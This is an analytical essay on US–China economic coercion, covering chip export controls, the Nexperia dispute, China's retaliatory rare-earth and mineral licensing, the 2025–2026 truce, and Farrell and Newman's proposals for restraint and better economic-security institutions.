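The AI diffusion rule of January 2025 gave many friendly countries a reason to hedge. It divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen close allies and partners, including the Netherlands, Japan and Taiwan, could buy advanced American AI chips with few limits. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could buy almost none. Most other countries faced a national quota of roughly 50,000 leading chips through 2027, though companies that met US security conditions could obtain more.

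The middle tier included Israel, India and Switzerland, as well as Poland and Portugal, which are US allies in NATO. Under the rule, a Polish company planning a data centre would have depended on a quota for its Nvidia chips, and the next administration could cut that quota even though the company had done nothing to provoke the US. The company had good reason to want a second supplier, but Huawei could not make enough chips even for China.

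The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. BIS, which enforces the controls, said that the rule would have harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status, in effect accepting part of Farrell and Newman's argument. But the withdrawal came too early to show how many customers would have left.

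It also didn't restore much confidence in American restraint. In the same month, as Lind and Mastanduno note, the administration called for worldwide restrictions on the use of Huawei's chips, which would have discouraged customers from turning to the main alternative. The November 2026 rule on remote access again singled out particular countries, though for a narrower purpose. It is another reminder to buyers in countries like Malaysia or Brazil that their access to American chips can change quickly.

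### Nexperia and Europe's two dependencies

The dispute over Nexperia in autumn 2025 showed that Europe could suffer from American and Chinese pressure at once. Nexperia is a Dutch company that makes simple, cheap chips for cars and other products. Washington had put its Chinese owner, Wingtech, on the Entity List in December 2024. The BIS affiliates rule, issued on 29 September 2025, covered companies at least half owned by listed firms, including Nexperia.

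The next day the Dutch government invoked a 1952 law that let it block decisions at Nexperia. It cited serious governance failures and a risk that Europe would lose important technology. A Dutch court then suspended the company's Chinese chief executive. Court documents showed that US officials had told the Dutch in June that Nexperia would probably have to replace him to avoid American restrictions. The Dutch government denied that it had acted under US pressure.

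China responded by blocking exports from Nexperia's Chinese operations, which packaged most of the company's chips. Carmakers in Europe and elsewhere soon warned of shortages. Beijing began to allow some exports after Trump and Xi reached a trade truce at the end of October, and the Dutch suspended their order on 19 November.

Farrell and Newman's argument fits part of the Nexperia case well. An American rule helped to put an ally in a difficult position, and relief came largely from a bargain between Washington and Beijing. But the shortage came from Europe's dependence on Chinese factories. A European government could reasonably respond by reducing its reliance on both countries, and in the short run it might move closer to the United States, despite the American rule, to protect itself from China.

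### The supply-chain critics and the Cold War precedent

Some scholars doubt that Washington ever had such a strong weapon. Emily Kilcrease, a former US trade official, and the political scientist Sarah Bauerle Danzman argue that chip supply chains are hard to weaponize because many firms and states share control of them. Douglas Fuller, who studies China's chip industry, has separately made a similar argument. SWIFT can disconnect a bank by itself, but a ban on chipmaking equipment requires several companies in several countries to give up sales, and any one that keeps selling can undermine the ban.

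This weakens the case for applying the 2019 theory to chips, since authority over one hub is not enough. The foreign direct product rule partly makes up for this by letting Washington reach many of those companies through the American technology they use. But Kilcrease argues that such rules can make American companies lose customers well beyond China, which supports Farrell and Newman. The need for so many partners also makes their warning about allies more important.

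Lind and Mastanduno reach a similar conclusion from the history of CoCom, the group through which the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1949 to 1994. Its members had a common enemy, met regularly to agree on lists of banned goods, and did at most 10 percent of their trade with the Soviet bloc. Even so, they quarrelled often, and some of their companies broke the rules. In the 1980s the Japanese firm Toshiba Machine and the Norwegian firm Kongsberg sold the Soviets machinery for making quieter submarine propellers.

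The worst quarrel began after Poland declared martial law in 1981. The Reagan administration extended its sanctions to foreign companies helping to build a Soviet gas pipeline to Western Europe. European governments told their companies to ignore the American order and fulfil their contracts. Margaret Thatcher, one of Reagan's closest allies, said that Britain had been "deeply wounded by a friend".

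Lind and Mastanduno think conditions are harder now. China is the largest trading partner of Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Germany, and European governments do not see it as the kind of direct threat the Soviet Union was. US officials also negotiate with each government separately. Lind and Mastanduno expect Washington to keep widening the controls and its partners to become less willing to enforce them. The MATCH Act, which appeared after they wrote, fits that prediction closely.

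Lind and Mastanduno present their findings as a caution against optimism about weaponized interdependence, but Farrell and Newman never expected it to keep working regardless of how Washington used it. Farrell told Krugman that such an arrangement would not be stable unless the country using it was "extremely careful". The two pairs actually disagree about formal cooperation. Farrell and Newman want the United States to coordinate better with its allies, whereas Lind and Mastanduno think that a new CoCom would backfire by forcing those allies to choose between Washington and Beijing.

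Defenders of the controls can also point to CoCom's history. Washington dropped the pipeline sanctions in late 1982, and the group lasted another twelve years. Allies can be furious with the United States and still cooperate, especially if it backs down in time. The Dutch are now asking Congress to back down before the MATCH Act becomes law.

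## Retaliation, escalation and Newman's remedies

China has already retaliated, while the Dutch are still appealing to Congress. In their 2023 *Foreign Affairs* essay, Farrell and Newman worried that Washington and Beijing could slide into tit-for-tat escalation without either planning it. Officials in a hurry use the tools they already have, and Washington had kept its tools of coercion while losing much of its understanding of the economy. Farrell and Newman thought China would probably respond in kind, and that "a mix of miscalculations and overreactions" could then endanger the world economy.

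They based this on the history of financial sanctions. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials improvised sanctions from old emergency powers and had some early successes, such as bringing Iran to nuclear talks. Sanctions then became a habit, even after Jack Lew, Barack Obama's Treasury secretary, warned that overusing them could drive countries away from the dollar.

China can retaliate in ways that most targets of sanctions cannot. It refines roughly 90 percent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in strong magnets for cars, wind turbines and missiles. Edward Fishman, a former US sanctions official, explains in *How to Fight an Economic War* (2026) that China can cut off these exports at little cost to itself. It earned only about $3.4 billion from exporting rare earths and magnets in 2024. He cites an estimate by US Geological Survey researchers that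 losing 30 percent of the supply of one rare earth, neodymium, would cost the American economy more than $600 billion.

### Chip controls, tariffs and China's responses

China usually imposed mineral controls after a foreign measure, according to *Security Holism*, Combs's testimony to a congressional commission (2025). *China's Long Economic War* (Liu, 2025) likewise links later Chinese measures to American actions.

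| Date | Chinese measure | What came just before | Likely main trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | Licences for gallium and germanium, used in chips | Japan and the Netherlands joined the US chip controls | Chip controls |
| October 2023 | Licences for graphite, used in batteries | An EU inquiry into Chinese electric cars, then new US chip controls | Unclear |
| 3 December 2024 | Ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | New US chip controls, one day earlier | Chip controls |
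| 4 February 2025 | Licences for tungsten and four other metals | A 10 percent US tariff | Tariffs |
| 4 April 2025 | Licences for seven rare earths | Trump's worldwide tariffs, two days earlier | Tariffs |
| 9 October 2025 | Licences for goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths | The BIS affiliates rule, ten days earlier | US export controls |

The December 2024 ban is the clearest case of retaliation for the chip controls. China officially says such measures are meant to keep materials out of foreign weapons. But on the day of the ban, its commerce ministry also complained that Washington had "politicized and weaponized economic, trade and technological issues".

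People disagree more about why China introduced rare-earth licences in April 2025. Camba (2025), in *Today's Rare Earths Conflict Echoes the 1973 Oil Crisis*, attributes them to both tariffs and chip controls, while Combs attributes them to the tariffs. China first matched the American tariffs exactly, but equal tariffs hurt China more because it sells more to the United States than it buys. Combs says it added the licences to make up the difference. The timing supports Combs, though the chip controls probably helped China prepare. The Carnegie Endowment's *Rocks vs. Chips* (2025) describes the 2023 licences as "mapping tools" that showed Chinese officials where the minerals went and whom a cut would hurt.

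China also learned to respond faster. It took nine months to answer the October 2022 rule, partly because it was still building the legal and customs systems it needed. By December 2024 it took one day, and Combs thinks it had probably prepared its later measures in advance.

The early measures did limited damage because American companies stockpiled gallium and germanium, and some supplies probably reached them through third countries. The April 2025 licences did much more damage. Within weeks, Ford had temporarily closed a factory that makes its Explorer SUV because it was short of magnets, and the arms manufacturer Raytheon was looking for another source of a mineral it needs for Tomahawk missiles.

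### The bargains of 2025 and the truce since

Farrell and Newman opened *The Weaponized World Economy* with the "framework deal" that Washington and Beijing announced in June 2025, writing that the United States was finding out what it was like to "have others do unto it as it has eagerly done unto others". In their account, Washington eased chip restrictions so that China would ease its restrictions on rare earths. American companies could again sell chip-design software in China, and Nvidia could again sell its weakened H20 chip there.

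The concession was smaller than it sounds, because Washington had restricted both products only that spring, and the deal mostly returned the chip controls to where they had been in March. But it also showed Beijing that Washington would bargain over rules it had justified on national security grounds. Although tariffs had started this round, Washington settled it partly by easing chip controls.

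The October round came closest to the miscalculation that Farrell and Newman had feared. American officials issued a rule about the subsidiaries of listed companies, and China answered with one that could have covered cars and chips made anywhere in the world. US Trade Representative Jamieson Greer said this was "not proportional retaliation". Treasury Secretary Bessent suggested that a Chinese negotiator had "gone rogue", though Farrell, writing alone, guessed that Bessent was giving Xi a way to back down. China's earlier measures look more deliberate. Combs describes them as defensive and roughly proportionate, so the escalation before October was less accidental than the 2023 warning implied.

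Trump and Xi met in South Korea at the end of October and agreed to a one-year truce. China suspended its new rare-earth rule, and Washington suspended the affiliates rule. According to Fishman, Washington also began to ease its restrictions on Nvidia's advanced chips. That December it approved the H200, which was a much larger concession than the H20.

Most of the truce has survived so far. On 9 November 2026 China extended its suspension of the October 2025 controls until 10 January 2027 (AsiaOne, 2026, *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January*). A week later, days before Trump and Xi were to meet in Shenzhen, BIS announced its rule on remote access to chips. Beijing expressed "strong dissatisfaction" (Ganglani, 2026, *What's at stake for Trump and Xi in Shenzhen*), and its commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. The summit left the disputes over AI chips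 and export controls unresolved (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*).

China nevertheless held back. On 24 November it extended its suspension of the 2024 ban on gallium, germanium and antimony exports to 27 January 2027, according to Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026). In 2024 China had retaliated within a day of new American chip controls. This time Beijing seemed to value its relationship with Trump more than an immediate response. In China Money Network's *Xi Courts Trump in China as Chip Fight Tests Ties* (2026), Alicia Garcia Herrero, an economist at the bank Natixis, called Trump "Xi's best option" and said that officials in Beijing blamed divisions within his administration for the new rule.

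The truce leaves considerable pressure in place. Exporters still need case-by-case licences for the seven rare earths that China restricted in April 2025, according to Global Rift's *China's Rare-Earth Truce Now Expires January 10* (2026). Combs expects Beijing to adjust how many licences it grants but never to drop the requirement.

### How China copied the American system

Until 2023 China mostly punished other countries by quietly blocking their exports, including Norwegian salmon in 2010 and Australian barley and wine in 2021. Because it rarely announced these restrictions, it could deny them. It has since built a formal system that closely resembles the American one.

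The Export Control Law of 2020 gave China a single legal basis for export controls. Officials had drafted it in 2017, before the chip controls, to fight American tariffs and export controls. Article 44 lets China enforce its rules abroad, and Article 48 lets it retaliate against a country that abuses export controls. Regulations on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, followed in 2024. They combined several lists of restricted goods, created a register of foreign buyers much like the US Entity List, and let the commerce ministry act when restricted goods passed through third countries. They took effect on 1 December, and China used them for its mineral ban two days later.

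The October 2025 rule was China's version of the foreign direct product rule. Gerard DiPippo of Eurasia Group, a consultancy, said on Trivium China's podcast that under a literal reading, Beijing could claim authority over a Polish factory's sale of a car to France if the car contained a Chinese battery. The rule is suspended, and nobody has fully tested it. China has also copied the American controls on chipmaking machines. In December 2023 it banned exports of equipment for processing rare earths and making magnets, which makes it harder for other countries to build their own industry.

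China's licences also give it information, because foreign companies have to describe their supply chains when they apply. DiPippo thinks Beijing uses the answers to detect smuggling and keep buyers from stockpiling. In the terms of the 2019 theory, the licences give China both the panopticon effect and the chokepoint effect. Farrell points out that Washington did something similar in 2021, when it told chipmakers such as TSMC to hand over data about their customers or be compelled to.

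China has less experience of enforcing its law abroad, and the Carnegie Endowment expected its ability to do so to be "quite limited in the short run". Kumar (2026), in *China is Armed for an Age of Protracted Economic Warfare*, writes that China has also added ideas of its own, and traces the whole toolkit to a 2015 national security law.

### Why Farrell and Newman compare it to nuclear proliferation

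Farrell and Newman compare the spread of economic weapons to that of nuclear weapons. For a few years after 1945, only the United States had the atomic bomb. When other countries built their own, the US government had to create new institutions and work out how each side would react to the other. Farrell and Newman think it now has to do the same for economic weapons, because it can no longer use them without expecting retaliation.

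The comparison works well for the loss of a monopoly and for the fact that each side can now seriously harm the other, which the Carnegie Endowment calls "mutually assured disruption". It also helps explain the truce, since both governments suspended their most far-reaching rules after seeing what the other could do.

The nuclear analogy works less well as a guide to how economic weapons work. No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, but governments use economic ones all the time. Economic damage is gradual and often reversible, so a government may think it can risk one more restriction. A chokepoint also disappears once the target finds another supplier, which gives a government a reason to use it early, whereas a nuclear missile still works after an enemy has spent ten years preparing for it. Private companies own most of the chokepoints, and they have their own interests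 in selling.

Deterrence is therefore likely to be weaker than nuclear deterrence was between the United States and the Soviet Union. Those two countries also traded little with each other, so neither could do much harm by cutting off supplies.

### Camba and Fishman on how to fight back

In *The Burn and the Choke*, Camba (2026) argues that American chip controls would outlast a Chinese rare-earth ban if both sides used their weapons fully. A rare-earth ban does the most harm at the start. Higher prices then make mines and refineries outside China profitable and persuade governments to subsidize them. Western companies already know how to refine rare earths and stopped mainly because Chinese supplies were cheap. A ban also hurts Chinese magnet makers, since traders in China hold back stock when they expect shortages. After a disruption in August 2025, the Chinese price of one important rare-earth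 oxide rose by about 40 percent.

Camba thinks chips are different because by the time China can make one generation, American companies are selling a better one. China's purchases of permitted chips also help fund the next generation. Smuggling has not closed the gap. He cites a median estimate that China smuggled in 140,000 advanced chips in 2024, which supplied only 6 to 10 percent of its AI computing capacity.

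Camba is probably right about the long run, but the 2025 bargains depended on the first few weeks. Carmakers ran short of magnets long before any new refinery could open, and Washington made concessions. Camba expects many of the new projects to reach full capacity only by the early 2030s. DiPippo thinks China will keep a lot of leverage from minerals for at least five years and will have other chokepoints by then. He and a colleague found that China has at least half of the world market in about 300 types of intermediate goods, which other manufacturers use to make their products. China might hesitate to restrict the more valuable ones. It exports over $60 billion of batteries a year, according to Combs, while its whole rare-earth industry is worth one or two billion.

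Camba's point about Chinese money also assumes that Beijing lets its companies buy American chips, and it has discouraged them from buying the H20.

Fishman wants the United States to prepare more carefully for economic war. The economist Adam Posen thinks China can always out-escalate the United States, so he recommends détente until America is less dependent. Fishman objects that this would give Beijing a veto over American policy. He thinks the strongest American chokepoints, including the dollar, advanced chips and jet engines, are harder to replace than China's, and that Washington mainly lacks the willingness to bear economic costs. He would build up threats that could make Beijing back down, find enough rare earths elsewhere to break China's monopoly, and persuade the public to accept some economic pain.

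Fishman agrees with Farrell and Newman that each use of a chokepoint encourages others to escape it, and that Washington should know what it wants before it acts. On chips, he argues that Washington should sell to China and keep the threat of a cut-off in reserve if it wants to deter an attack on Taiwan, but cut off the chips now if it wants to weaken China's military before a war. The Trump administration has moved between these two approaches.

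Fishman and Newman differ over what counts as a successful threat. Fishman's example is ZTE, which nearly collapsed in 2018 when Washington cut off its American parts and survived only because Xi asked Trump for a reprieve. But Newman, Tan and their colleagues found that the ban was one of the shocks that turned Beijing toward self-reliance, so Washington's quick victory also gave China a lasting reason to protect itself. Fishman does not fully explain how his strategy would win such victories without pushing China too far toward self-reliance.

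### Newman's remedies

Newman's proposals, almost all of them written with Farrell, start from the view that Washington cannot use restraint well if it does not understand the economy it is disrupting. In 2023 Farrell and Newman complained that officials relied on incomplete commercial databases and on whatever companies reluctantly told them. Companies often did not know who supplied their own suppliers. They proposed several changes:

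- The government would publish an economic security strategy, so that agencies and the public knew what "de-risking" meant in practice.
- A new intelligence service for economic security would have the same standing as the existing intelligence agencies. At a minimum, Washington would properly staff the White House science office and revive the Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress until 1995.
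- Agencies would hire more people who understand logistics and materials science, and fewer economists and political scientists.
- A small Economic Security Council would mediate between the National Security Council and the National Economic Council. Alternatively, some staff could work for both.

They also wanted officials to consider a restriction's potential harm before imposing it. Their model was an EU plan to rate trade links as high, medium or low risk and also assess the risks of the policy response. Before adopting the affiliates rule, officials would have had to ask which Chinese products American factories could not do without and whether Beijing was likely to withhold them.

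This would limit coercion through better procedure. Farrell and Newman did not say which goods or countries should be off limits, or how large a risk should stop a measure. Fishman is more specific and wants Congress to exempt more sectors from sanctions it has not approved, and to restrict the president's power to sanction treaty allies.

Some of the proposals would be fairly easy to carry out. A president could probably create the council by executive order, as Bill Clinton did with the National Economic Council in 1993. The council might have been useful in November 2026, when Treasury and Commerce quarrelled in public over Megaspeed. An intelligence service would be much harder to create, because it would need money from Congress and data that companies prefer to keep secret. It could also be dangerous, as Farrell and Newman themselves warned, because a "rogue president such as Trump"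 could use detailed maps of the economy to reward friends and punish enemies. They called their suggestions a starting point for debate and gave no budget or draft law.

Since then Washington has moved the other way. In their 2025 essay, Farrell and Newman accused the second Trump administration of gutting the expertise it needed to compete with China. In October 2025, Farrell added that the National Security Council had lost more than half its staff, including its main China specialists, and that Trump's personal decisions had replaced careful process, so he expected American responses to become unpredictable. Beijing, meanwhile, has been working on its own version of what Farrell and Newman recommended. On the Trivium podcast, Combs described a State Council policy that makes several agencies responsible for keeping foreign supply-chain weaknesses from disrupting Chinese industry.

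More staff would not guarantee restraint. Washington built up the chip controls under Biden, when the National Security Council was much stronger, and Farrell acknowledges that it regularly made big mistakes even then. Expertise could also help officials find better chokepoints to exploit.

In the long run, Farrell and Newman favor détente and some form of arms control for economic weapons. Critics of the present truce think Washington has already gone too far toward détente. Sam Bresnick, writing for Perry World House, argues that Beijing's rare-earth controls frightened the administration into a "tech détente" that may sacrifice a lasting technological advantage for short-term stability. Farrell and Newman want a more durable arrangement than this, but they have not worked out its terms.

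The truce is a crude beginning, with each side suspending named rules until a fixed date. A lasting agreement would be harder to verify than a nuclear one, in which inspectors can count missiles. A government can suspend an export rule but keep the officials, company data and legal powers needed to restore it within a day. Farrell doubted that China would withdraw its October 2025 rule, and thought the bureaucracy behind it would remain even if it did.
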